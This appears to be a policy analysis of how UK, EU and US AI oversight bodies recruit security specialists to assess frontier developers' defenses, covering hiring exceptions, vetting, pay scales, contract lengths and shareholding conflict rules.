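The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to hire on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including those for temporary appointments, secondments and people with highly specialist skills.

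Departments can usually make temporary appointments without asking the Civil Service Commission. According to the Commission's annual report for 2024–25, they need its approval in advance if the appointment will last more than two years or if the salary reaches the minimum for pay band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, which is director level. The technical allowance can push an engineer's pay over that threshold even if the engineer manages nobody. Without a special arrangement, the institute would have to seek approval for each such hire.

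That would be too slow for this labor market. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also argued that the civil service lacked the skills. In its *Response* to questions about its appointments since July 2024, DSIT said that many of its recent exceptions were short-term technical hires for the institute.

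The Commission's solution was the class approval, in which it approves a set number of appointments before the department knows whom it will appoint. Suppose the Commission has approved ten temporary research engineers above the pay threshold. The institute hears about a good candidate, holds its technical and behavioral interviews, and makes an offer without advertising the job. It then reports the appointment to the Commission and has nine left. To hire an eleventh engineer, or someone for a kind of job the approval doesn't cover, it has to go back to the Commission.

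Class approvals started as a pilot with a small number of posts. The Commission restricted the types of job and specified how the institute had to assess candidates. It allowed more posts after the institute improved its processes and reporting, and has since offered similar approvals to other organizations. It publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of people appointed at or above the pay threshold, except where confidentiality prevents it.

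The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at the institute that the Commission learned of between April and October 2025. They include a head of testing, a head of alignment, several software and research engineers, and a chief information security officer. The total number of exceptions was probably higher, since the list leaves out anyone below Pay Band 2.

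None of the 15 job titles suggests a role judging developers' defenses. The closest is information security officer, but someone with that title normally protects their own organization. The institute needs one because developers give it access to models before release.

All 15 appointments last 24 months, which is short for an assessor, who might have to wait for Developed Vetting before seeing secret intelligence on state attackers. If vetting took 95 days, the government's target when the National Audit Office examined it, the assessor would spend 13 percent of the appointment waiting. In its older advertisement for cybersecurity researchers, the institute sought people who could stay for at least 24 months and work at least four days a week.

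The two-year limit has exceptions. In 2024–25, departments across the civil service asked the Commission to extend 49 appointments at or above the pay threshold. It approved 41 of these requests in full and refused two. Departments can also make a temporary employee permanent through an assessment process that the Commission considers fair and based on merit, and the Commission looked at 39 such cases that year. Still, an engineer who gives up unvested shares to join the institute can't be sure of getting an extension or a permanent job.

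Like US direct-hire authority, a class approval speeds up hiring but doesn't raise pay. The institute needs the approval partly because the allowance often raises pay to a level at which the normal rules would slow hiring.

Secondments could bring in people whom the institute can't afford to employ. A secondee works in government but stays on another organization's staff, and that organization may keep paying their usual salary. Nearly half of the 461 exception requests the Commission considered in 2024–25 were for secondments, and it notes that secondees' industry salaries are often above the threshold. A security consultancy could lend the institute an expert in hardware attacks, but it would make much less sense for a frontier developer to lend someone to judge its own defenses.

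There are good reasons to keep exceptions rare. Open competition makes it harder for officials to hire their friends and can turn up strong candidates whom nobody in the organization knows. After several civil service appointments attracted public attention in the summer of 2024, the Commission reviewed exceptions that departments had made on their own authority. It was largely satisfied, but found that departments had occasionally failed to justify an appointment fully. It recommended that they record how they found the person, why they couldn't hold a competition and whether there was any conflict of interest.

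These records would be especially important for security assessors, because experienced people in this field often know one another from the same few companies and agencies. A regulator that hired by asking its staff for names might end up with a team of former colleagues who all trust the same defenses.

### Vetting and nationality

The institute asks for much less vetting at the start than its American counterpart. A recruit needs a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a basic pre-employment check. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some posts require more vetting. The US center's advertisement for a cyber offense job excluded anyone without a current TS/SCI clearance.

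This means the institute can hire an engineer straight from a frontier developer and put them to work on unclassified tests. If it later needed the engineer to study secret intelligence about state attackers, it could apply for higher vetting then. This seems better than the American approach for a team of assessors, as long as a few members already have the necessary clearance.

Foreign specialists face more uncertainty. In its November invitation, the institute encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the standard nationality requirements, and it may be able to hire people of any nationality. The jobs advertised in April were open mainly to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and European citizens with certain residence rights. The department also couldn't sponsor visas for those jobs. An American engineer in San Francisco with no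 right to work in Britain couldn't have been hired for the April jobs, but might have been hired through the November invitation.

None of these advertisements sets a minimum period of UK residence. Jobs that require higher clearance often do, and an assessor's job might well require it.

### Pay at Britain's security agencies

The most obvious British employers of people who understand state attackers are GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organizations defend themselves. Reliable current figures for what they pay experienced specialists are hard to find. The institute's cyber team works with the Centre, so it may be able to use some of the Centre's expertise without matching its salaries.

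A job at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, gives some idea of pay for related work. In June 2026 the institute advertised for an offensive security engineer on a two-year contract at £45,505 to £51,465. The engineer would build tools and test environments for a unit that studies how AI could change cyberattacks. The unit is part of a government program, the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Applicants needed a working understanding of areas such as penetration testing, exploit development or malware analysis, which a team assessing developers' defenses would also want.

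Candidates had to be eligible for Developed Vetting. They had to state their birthplace and nationality at birth, and confirm that they had lived in the UK for the past ten years or explain why not. The Turing Institute warned that government partners' restrictions on nationality, previous nationalities and foreign connections could also rule people out.

The lowest salary at the AI Security Institute, £65,000, is 26 percent above the top of the Alan Turing Institute's range, and the highest is almost three times the top of that range. The two jobs may not be equally senior, but even a senior Turing Institute post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, advertised in October 2026 at £96,000 to £115,000, pays less than Level 6 at the AI Security Institute.

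Most of the difference comes from the technical allowance. The offensive security salary falls between the AI Security Institute's base pay at Level 3 (£40,850) and Level 5 (£63,165). Without the allowance, the two employers would offer similar pay to early- and mid-career staff.

The comparison also suggests that a clearance has little effect on public pay in Britain. The Turing Institute has stricter vetting but pays less. Someone who meets its conditions and has the right technical skills could apply to the AI Security Institute, go through lighter checks and earn at least £13,500 more.

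### Who joins and who leaves

The AI Security Institute has persuaded some people to leave frontier developers. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. The institute's April advertisements mention senior researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

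Claims about how well the institute recruits are harder to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They cite the Commission's article on class approvals, in which the Commission praises a scheme it helped to design and the institute's Jade Leung thanks the Commission for its help. Neither is a neutral judge, and the article doesn't report how many candidates turned down an offer or how long hiring took.

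There is even less evidence about whether people stay. The institute doesn't appear to publish an attrition rate or a count of staff who have moved to developers. The earliest 24-month appointments on the 2025 list should end around April 2027, and later lists may show who got an extension. But people who became permanent or went back to a developer might disappear from the list, so the institute would also need to publish what happened to them.

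The institute had eight openings on its job board in October 2026, while the US center had none. At least four of the eight were invitations to express interest rather than definite vacancies. The cyber team's invitation, for people at any level of seniority, was still open in late November. The short list could mean that the teams are nearly full or that the institute has little money for new posts. It doesn't suggest that the institute has dozens of jobs it can't fill at the salaries it offers.

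The institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, was interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Leung, who had helped set up the institute, gave up her full-time job as its chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her decision is therefore weak evidence that low pay drives people out.

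Burnham's government also abolished DSIT, the department that had negotiated the class approvals. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected any such reorganization to take 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. He asked the government to ensure that the institute could maintain its momentum. The department that replaced DSIT presumably inherited the approvals, but a candidate considering a two-year appointment might want to know whether the new department's officials will support an extension.

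### Models or company defenses?

The institute doesn't seem to publish how many of its staff work on developers' own security. Its public descriptions suggest that the number is small and that most of its technical staff study models.

The cyber team tests whether AI models can find software vulnerabilities, move through a network and carry out long technical tasks without much help. It builds practice networks, known as cyber ranges, for the models to attack. Like the US center's tests, these don't measure how easily someone could steal a model. The other teams on the October job board cover subjects such as chemical and biological risks, human influence and alignment.

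The "vulnerabilities" that officials say the institute has found are usually weaknesses in a model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with developers to measure AI capabilities and recommend ways to reduce risks, and that its tests had found many vulnerabilities in models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Star describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. If they succeed, the developer learns that its safeguards against misuse are weak, but not whether an intruder could copy the model weights from its servers.

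Some of the cyber staff could probably learn to do both kinds of work. In its older advertisement for researchers, the institute asked for experience in at least one of several areas, including penetration testing and finding software vulnerabilities. People with that background could examine a developer's network. The institute would probably still need to recruit specialists in hardware, insider threats and physical security, because it has little reason to employ them for testing models.

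The institute would also need access to developers' defenses. It already depends on developers' goodwill to test their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Inspecting their defenses would be more intrusive, because assessors would need to see network designs, staff access records and perhaps the data centers themselves. A developer reluctant to share a new model would probably be even more reluctant to allow such an inspection.

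The institute's success in hiring AI researchers is therefore only partial evidence that Britain could recruit assessors. Researchers there get early access to new models and plenty of computing power, which would probably matter less to an assessor. An assessor might compare £145,000 with a developer's offer on money alone.

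## The EU AI Office's contract agents

The EU AI Office can legally demand information from developers, and in July 2026 it began looking for people who know how to protect model weights. Neither the UK institute nor the US testing center seems to have advertised for that skill. But the Office offers one-year contracts, and an engineer with five years' experience would start on a basic salary of about €5,000 a month. Allowances and low tax make the pay worth considerably more than that, but still far less than a frontier developer pays.

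### The call for 40 agents

The European Commission expects to hire about 40 contract agents for the Office during 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. A contract agent is an EU employee on a fixed-term contract. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The ten kinds of technology specialist include a security specialist, with skills such as model weight security, confidential computing, security auditing and red-teaming, and an infrastructure specialist, who understands AI chips and their supply chain. Together, these two would have much of the expertise an assessment team needs, except on insider threats.

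The Office may hire very few of these people. If half of the 40 posts went to technologists, split evenly among the ten kinds, it would hire two security specialists. The tasks listed for technologists are mostly evaluating models and investigating possible breaches of the Act. They don't include inspecting a developer's servers, though a breach of the Act's cybersecurity rules could presumably lead to that.

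Applicants must be EU citizens, with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. English counts, so most engineers from continental Europe would easily meet the language requirement. The citizenship rule is much more restrictive because it excludes the Americans and Britons who make up much of the security staff at frontier developers. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, and that such people often move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

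In 2024 the Commission required technology specialists to have a master's degree and at least a year of technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The new call sets neither requirement for technologists, although the EU's general staff rules normally require a university degree at this level.

Candidates also have to pass a computer-based, multiple-choice test. They first register in a database, which the Commission searches whenever a post becomes vacant. The Commission may then invite the best matches to take the test or attend an interview. A multiple-choice test can't show whether someone could find a way into a data center, so the interviewers would have to judge that.

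Applications closed on September 8, 2026, and the jobs will become available during 2027, so a successful candidate could wait four to fifteen months. The UK institute's class approvals exist to avoid delays like this.

The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. An engineer who gives up unvested shares for this job would be guaranteed only one year of work, half of what the UK institute's temporary specialists get.

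The posts themselves depend on two EU budgets. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament agreed on the 2027 budget in November, according to EUbusiness' *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget* (2026). But the seven-year budget that starts in 2028 was still under negotiation late that month, when the president of the European Council put forward a revised proposal, according to Europe Data's *European Council presents revised proposal for EU's next seven-year budget* (2026). The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment depending on the outcome. Someone who joined in late 2027 would spend most of the first contract under the seven-year budget.

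### Intelligence without a clearance

The eligibility conditions don't include a security clearance, so the Office can consider candidates whom the US center's clearance rule would exclude. But an assessor who can't see intelligence about state attackers will tend to be too lenient.

The Commission doesn't appear to have explained how such intelligence would reach its contract agents. An agent could apply for clearance after joining. The EU leaves the background investigation to the agent's own country, so the wait would vary with nationality. If clearance took six months, half of the first contract would be over.

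Even with clearance, assessors might not get the intelligence they need, because the Commission has no counterpart to the National Security Agency or GCHQ and relies on what member states choose to share. A national agency might tell the Office that attackers can defeat a certain kind of chip isolation without revealing how it knows. An assessor could then stop giving the developer credit for that control, but couldn't check the claim or work out which other designs have the same weakness. A few cleared officials working alongside the contract agents could probably handle the most sensitive material if they had the technical skill to understand it.

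### Grades and starting pay

The EU sorts contract agents into four function groups, from manual and support work (FG I) to advisory and technical work (FG IV). Technology specialists are in FG IV, which covers grades 13 to 18, each with seven steps. From July 2025, basic pay in this group ran from €4,449 to €9,335 a month, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025).

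Few people at the AI Office are likely to get near the top of that range, because recruits start close to the bottom and can stay for only six years. The *Commission Decision of 16.10.2017 on the general provisions for implementing Article 79(2)* (2017) makes the starting grade depend on experience. During talks with staff unions over a draft, the commissioner responsible agreed to reduce the years needed for a higher starting grade, according to Union Syndicale's *Contract Agents General Implementation Policy’s Conciliation*.

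Contract agents now appear to need five years' experience to start at grade 14. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, starts people with less than five years' experience at grade 13, on €4,449 a month, and everyone else at grade 14, on €5,034. The AI Office's pay examples from 2024 also distinguish between two years' experience and more than five. They include no higher experience level, so it isn't clear how much more a specialist with 15 years would get.

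Staff move up a step every two years. An agent who started at grade 14 and stayed for six years would reach step 3, which pays only 4 percent more than step 1. Most of any pay increase would come from the annual salary update that all EU staff receive.

The 2026 salary update will be backdated to July 1. Union Syndicale (2026) expected it to exceed 3 percent, which would raise the FG IV minimum to at least €4,583. The Official Journal published the 2025 table on December 11, so the new one should appear around the same date. Higher pension contributions will offset part of the raise. They also rose in July, from 13.1 to 14.1 percent of basic salary, which costs an employee at grade 13 about €45 a month, or roughly a third of a 3 percent raise.

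### From basic salary to take-home pay

EU staff receive allowances that depend on their families and where they come from, and they pay EU tax instead of national income tax. The example below is for an agent at grade 13, step 1, who has one child and moves to Brussels from another country. It uses the rates from July 2025, before the pension contribution rose.

| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---|
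| Basic salary | €4,449 |
| Household allowance (€241 plus 2 percent of basic salary) | €330 |
| Dependent child allowance | €527 |
| Expatriation allowance (16 percent of the three amounts above) | €849 |
| **Total before deductions** | **€6,156** |
| Pension contribution (13.1 percent of basic salary) | –€583 |
| Health and accident insurance (1.8 percent of basic salary) | –€80 |
| EU tax and unemployment insurance | –€185 |
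| **Take-home pay** | **€5,307** |

The totals can be off by a euro because of rounding. The take-home figure comes from *Remuneration* (2025), a pay guide from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's part of an international fusion project. The guide gives net pay for the same grade and family situation in Spain, France and Germany, and removing each country's cost-of-living adjustment from all three gives the same Brussels figure. The €185 is what remains after the other deductions.

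Deductions together take less than 14 percent of the total, including at most 3 percent for EU tax. The tax rate rises to 45 percent on the highest slices of income, but the tax applies mainly to basic salary and is lower for staff with a child.

A private employee in Brussels who lost 45 percent of salary to national tax and social contributions would need about €9,650 a month, or €116,000 a year, to take home as much as the agent, who is exempt from national tax and has a basic salary of only €53,400 a year. The 45 percent is an assumption, and the true rate depends on income and family, but allowances and tax treatment make up a large part of the offer.

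The allowances are also badly targeted. A Belgian with no children, doing the same job at the same grade, would get neither the expatriation nor the family allowances and would take home about €3,750. In the AI Office's 2024 examples, having more than five years' experience instead of two added about €490 a month to take-home pay, while having two young children added €1,500. There are decent social reasons to help staff with families, especially those who have moved abroad, but the Office can't use this money to attract a particular expert in hardware attacks, who may be single and already live in Brussels.

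### Why the Commission uses contract agents

The Commission could hire security specialists as temporary agents, who are paid on a higher scale than contract agents, in the AD grades. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a team leader at the AI Office, lists a grade range of AD5 to AD12, which is misleading for outsiders. The small print sets AD5 as the normal starting grade unless a recent competition in the field has fixed another. The Commission can offer AD6 or AD7 for experience, responsibility or labor market conditions, and AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances.

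| Post | Basic monthly salary at step 1, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Contract agent, grade 13 | €4,449 |
| Contract agent, grade 14 | €5,034 |
| Temporary agent, AD5 | €6,153 |
| Temporary agent, AD7 | €7,876 |
| Temporary agent, AD8 | €8,911 |
| Lead scientific adviser, AD13 | €16,523 |

The lead scientific adviser, the Office's most senior technical expert, earns more than three times as much as a new grade 14 agent. EU pay rules therefore allow a lightly taxed salary of nearly €200,000 a year for someone the Commission considers important enough, but the Commission doesn't put security specialists in that category.

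The Commission says in its vacancy notice that it uses contract agents to add capacity in specialized fields where there aren't enough officials. Contract agents are also easier to recruit from outside. For a temporary post, the Commission must first consider existing officials and people who have passed an EU competition, and can hire outsiders only if none of them fits.

Budget constraints probably also help explain why the Commission hires contract agents for the AI Office. The EU's annual budget limits the number of permanent and temporary posts, but contract agents don't count toward that limit. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)578* (2018), a report on staffing in 2016, describes paying some contract staff from research programs, with little effect on the Commission's administrative budget. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission had no additional money in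 the long-term budget when it planned the AI Office. By hiring contract agents, it could get technical staff without waiting years for new posts.

The drawback is that people who investigate some of the world's richest companies are on contracts that EU law classes as "auxiliary". A developer's lawyers can draw out a case for several years, and the specialist who understands the evidence might leave before it ends. According to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*, the European Court of Auditors has criticized the main EU institutions more generally for relying too heavily on temporary staff, and found that they still struggle to attract certain specialists. The Commission is reviewing its organization, including how it develops talent, and recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

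### The hiring record

The AI Office took much longer to grow than the Commission had planned. It was supposed to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. About six months earlier, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in European Business Review that the Office had around 85 staff, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. Voss was arguing for a much bigger office and may have counted differently from the Commission. By the autumn of 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer, and it passed 140 only in 2026.

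These totals overstate the size of the regulator, because four of the Office's six units deal with subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models, had 36 people just before enforcement began. By October it had about 40, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but it isn't clear whether these are separate from the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027.

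The Commission has responded to doubts about its expertise by saying that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said this in a written reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If she is right, the Office already has more relevant people than its critics suggest. But cybersecurity is a broad field, and she didn't say in her reply how many of these staff have attacked a well-defended network or tracked a foreign intelligence service.

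The Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring in 2024. Transformer names three recruits with impressive backgrounds: Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jan Brauner, an Oxford and RAND researcher who was the safety unit's first employee. It doesn't describe any of them as a specialist in protecting model weights.

At least two people moved the other way in 2025, from the Office to the UK institute, according to their LinkedIn posts. The institute pays more, hires faster and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Two departures are too few to show a trend. The Commission doesn't seem to publish how many specialists leave or where they go, and there is no good public count for 2026.

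The two most important technical posts stayed empty the longest. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that both were vacant when the Office opened and that the Commission expected to announce appointments that summer at the earliest. After 100 days, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* contrasted the delay with hiring at the UK institute, which in its first three months had recruited people with a combined 50 years' experience at frontier developers.

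The safety unit got its head, Matthieu Delescluse, after about 18 months. He has two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Bertuzzi also noted that a recent departure was likely to bring further leadership changes.

Filling the post of lead scientific adviser took about two years. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in May 2025 despite dozens of candidates, Euronews (2025) reported. At one stage the Commission looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. It eventually chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, around the time enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His field is verification,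 which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended. His expertise could help the Office judge the proofs that RAND recommends for secure data centers, though it isn't the same as experience of breaking into one.

Pay alone is unlikely to explain the Office's problems, because the adviser's post was the best-paid technical job and also the slowest to fill. The salary may still have put off the strongest candidates, but the post drew dozens of applications, so much of the delay must have come from the selection process. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates for other jobs at the Office had accepted different offers while they waited. His organization campaigns for stricter AI regulation and helps fund Transformer's publisher, so he isn't a neutral source, but the Commission's own timetable for 2027 makes his account plausible.

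### Outside experts

The Office doesn't have to do all its technical work itself, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to evaluate models on its behalf. The panel's members serve for two years and have experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

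Outside contractors could ease the pay problem, because a security firm can pay its staff market salaries and charge the Commission for their time. The Office might hire a hardware specialist for six weeks even if it couldn't afford to employ one for years. It would still need permanent experts to choose the firm, define the work and check the result. Many of the best firms may also work for developers.

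There is little public information about how much evaluation the Office has contracted out, and none that suggests a contractor has examined a developer's defenses.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Office. But ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months later than selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Given that delay, ENISA is unlikely to have examined closely how Anthropic protects the model.

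So far the Office has relied mainly on asking questions, but a written answer about model weights is useful only if someone at the Office can tell what has been left out. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents, including how they had changed their security practices. The same month, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

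### Is the pay too low?

The Commission's vacancy notices offer a "competitive financial package" with healthcare and a pension. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be considered good in any member state and almost any other sector, but don't compete with what AI experts can earn.

The tax advantage doesn't close the pay gap with developers. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000. OpenAI's lowest advertised salary for an infrastructure security engineer is $266,000. An engineer who lost 45 percent of that to tax would keep about $146,000, more than the top of the Office's range before deductions. The engineer would usually receive equity as well.

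The Office's pay is much closer to what a specialist earns at an ordinary European company. The agent in the example takes home as much as someone earning roughly €116,000 before tax, and a government security expert or university researcher might well see that as a raise. The Office can probably recruit competent people from those backgrounds. It will find it harder to attract Europeans who have protected model weights at a frontier developer, and they are the ones who know where such defenses tend to fail.

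The Commission could improve its offer without changing the pay scales. If it appointed an experienced assessor as a temporary agent at AD7 instead of a contract agent at grade 14, basic pay would be 56 percent higher. Monthly take-home pay for someone without children who had moved to Brussels would rise from about €4,750 to €7,150. The first contract could also last three years instead of one, which might matter as much as the money to someone who would have to give up shares. The Commission would have to find the posts in its budget and consider its own officials first, but its rules already let it take labor market conditions into account.

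## Shareholdings, conflict rules and short-term appointments

US officials may not work on matters that could affect the value of their own shares. An engineer who leaves a frontier developer to assess its defenses therefore has to sell any vested shares in it and forfeits the rest. The government has found ways to let some recruits keep their shares, but an assessor can't safely keep shares in a developer. It has also found ways to pay others up to $400,000 a year, though agencies have rarely used their power to pay exceptional salaries.

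### What US law requires

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take a substantial personal part in any contract, investigation or similar matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest. Giving advice counts, so an assessor who only drafts a finding for someone else to sign could still break the law. The statute treats shares owned by a spouse or minor child as the employee's own, and does the same with the financial interests of any company with which the employee is discussing a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was willful.

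An employee can keep the shares and recuse, leaving the matter to colleagues. The official who appointed the employee can instead grant a waiver after deciding that the interest is too small to affect the employee's work, but that would be hard to justify for shares worth several years' salary. Ethics regulations also exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company that is a party to the matter. That would cover 169 Anthropic shares at the November 20 closing price of $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

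The remaining option is divestiture, or selling the shares. An agency that orders a sale normally allows up to 90 days. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets the employee defer capital gains tax until they sell the investments they buy with the proceeds. To qualify, the employee must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The certificate doesn't defer the income tax due when stock units vest.

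Selling the shares doesn't immediately free the employee to assess their old company. For a year after leaving it, they should generally stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorizes them to take part. A developer also can't easily help by letting a departing engineer keep unvested shares as a favor. A special payment of more than $10,000 made because the person is joining the government normally bars them from the company's matters for two years.

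### When employees can't sell or recuse

OpenAI is still private, so the $15,000 exemption doesn't apply to its shares. Those shares usually can't be sold without OpenAI's approval, which means the company could influence when one of its former engineers became free to assess it.

Anthropic's staff can sell their shares in stages. MarketWatch reported that up to 315 million shares held by employees, former employees and some executives became eligible for sale on the first day of trading. Four more batches follow between December 15 and February 2, and others over the rest of the year. Someone who joined the government in December 2026 might be unable to sell all their shares within the usual 90 days.

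Recusal works badly for an assessor whose whole job is inspecting a handful of frontier developers. It is better suited to an official with 50 duties, only one of which involves a former employer. An engineer with Anthropic shares couldn't examine Anthropic, and might have to stay away from OpenAI too, because a finding that forced OpenAI to delay a model could raise the value of those shares. OpenAI would also have good reason to object to a competitor's shareholder studying its network. The team would then be unable to use the knowledge of frontier defenses it hired the engineer for.

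### What a recruit would lose

Suppose a security engineer at Anthropic has 10,000 vested shares and 20,000 restricted stock units due to vest over the next two years, and leaves for a federal job. These figures are assumed, but 20,000 units is about a tenth of the average per employee when the company listed.

At $88.30 each, the vested shares are worth $883,000. The engineer has to sell them but keeps the money. If they were worth $50 each when they vested, the gain is $383,000. At an assumed tax rate of 20 percent, the certificate defers $76,600 in tax.

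The engineer gets nothing for the unvested units, which are worth $1,766,000.

| Federal salary | Amount in 2026 | Years of salary equal to the forfeited units |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule ceiling | $197,200 | 9.0 |
| Executive Schedule level I | $253,100 | 7.0 |
| Vice President's pay | $292,300 | 6.0 |
| Highest critical position pay approved for investment staff | $400,000 | 4.4 |

The figures for the units and the salaries are before tax. The engineer would have had to work two more years to receive the units, so the loss is best treated as $883,000 a year in pay, on top of any cut in salary.

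At $111.50, the price at which Anthropic opened on its first day of trading, the engineer would have given up $464,000 more.

Forfeiting unvested shares is a larger problem for recruits than the tax bill. The certificate helps with the tax, which equals a few months' salary, but no federal rule compensates recruits for the shares they lose.

### Rules in the UK and EU

British civil servants must declare shareholdings they could profit from through their official position, and their department can tell them to sell. The Civil Service Management Code also bars them from decisions that could affect the value of their investments. Breaking these rules is usually a disciplinary matter, and Britain has no direct equivalent of section 208. It also doesn't seem to offer civil servants a tax deferral like the US certificate, so a forced sale could be more expensive.

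The EU's Staff Regulations are closer to what a regulator of AI developers needs. Staff, including contract agents, may not keep an interest in a company under their institution's authority if the interest is large enough to impair their independence. The AI Office has authority over every major developer that sells in Europe, so any of its engineers with substantial shares in one would probably have to sell them, even if someone else handled that company's case.

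All three governments also limit what staff can do after they leave, but none of them automatically bars an assessor from joining a developer.

In the US, section 207 permanently bars former employees from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific case they worked on. Senior staff can't lobby their old department on any official matter for a year after leaving. This one-year ban generally applies to anyone whose basic pay, excluding locality payments, is at least 86.5 percent of Executive Schedule level II, or $197,220 in 2026. Employees on the General Schedule fall below this level, but most specialists hired on exceptional salaries would be above it. They could still take a job at a developer and advise it behind the scenes.

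For up to two years after leaving, British officials may need permission to take a new job, and their department can impose a waiting period or limit the work they do. EU staff must report new jobs for two years after leaving. The Commission can forbid a job that relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's interests.

A stricter rule would protect the assessments but make recruitment harder. Senior US bank examiners can't work for a bank they have overseen for a year after they leave the regulator. An AI security specialist might have only five or six possible employers among frontier developers, so the same restriction could exclude them from most of the best-paid jobs in the field. Without such a rule, an assessor might be too lenient with a company where they hope to work next.

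### Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the government's AI testing center. The administration replaced him within days. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

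Accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started. The Post's anonymous sources said he began work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, when officials asked him to resign. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes Burns as the center's previous director. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a new employee can start work before onboarding is complete, and the request to resign suggests that he already held the job.

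The Post's sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. Ball called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal."

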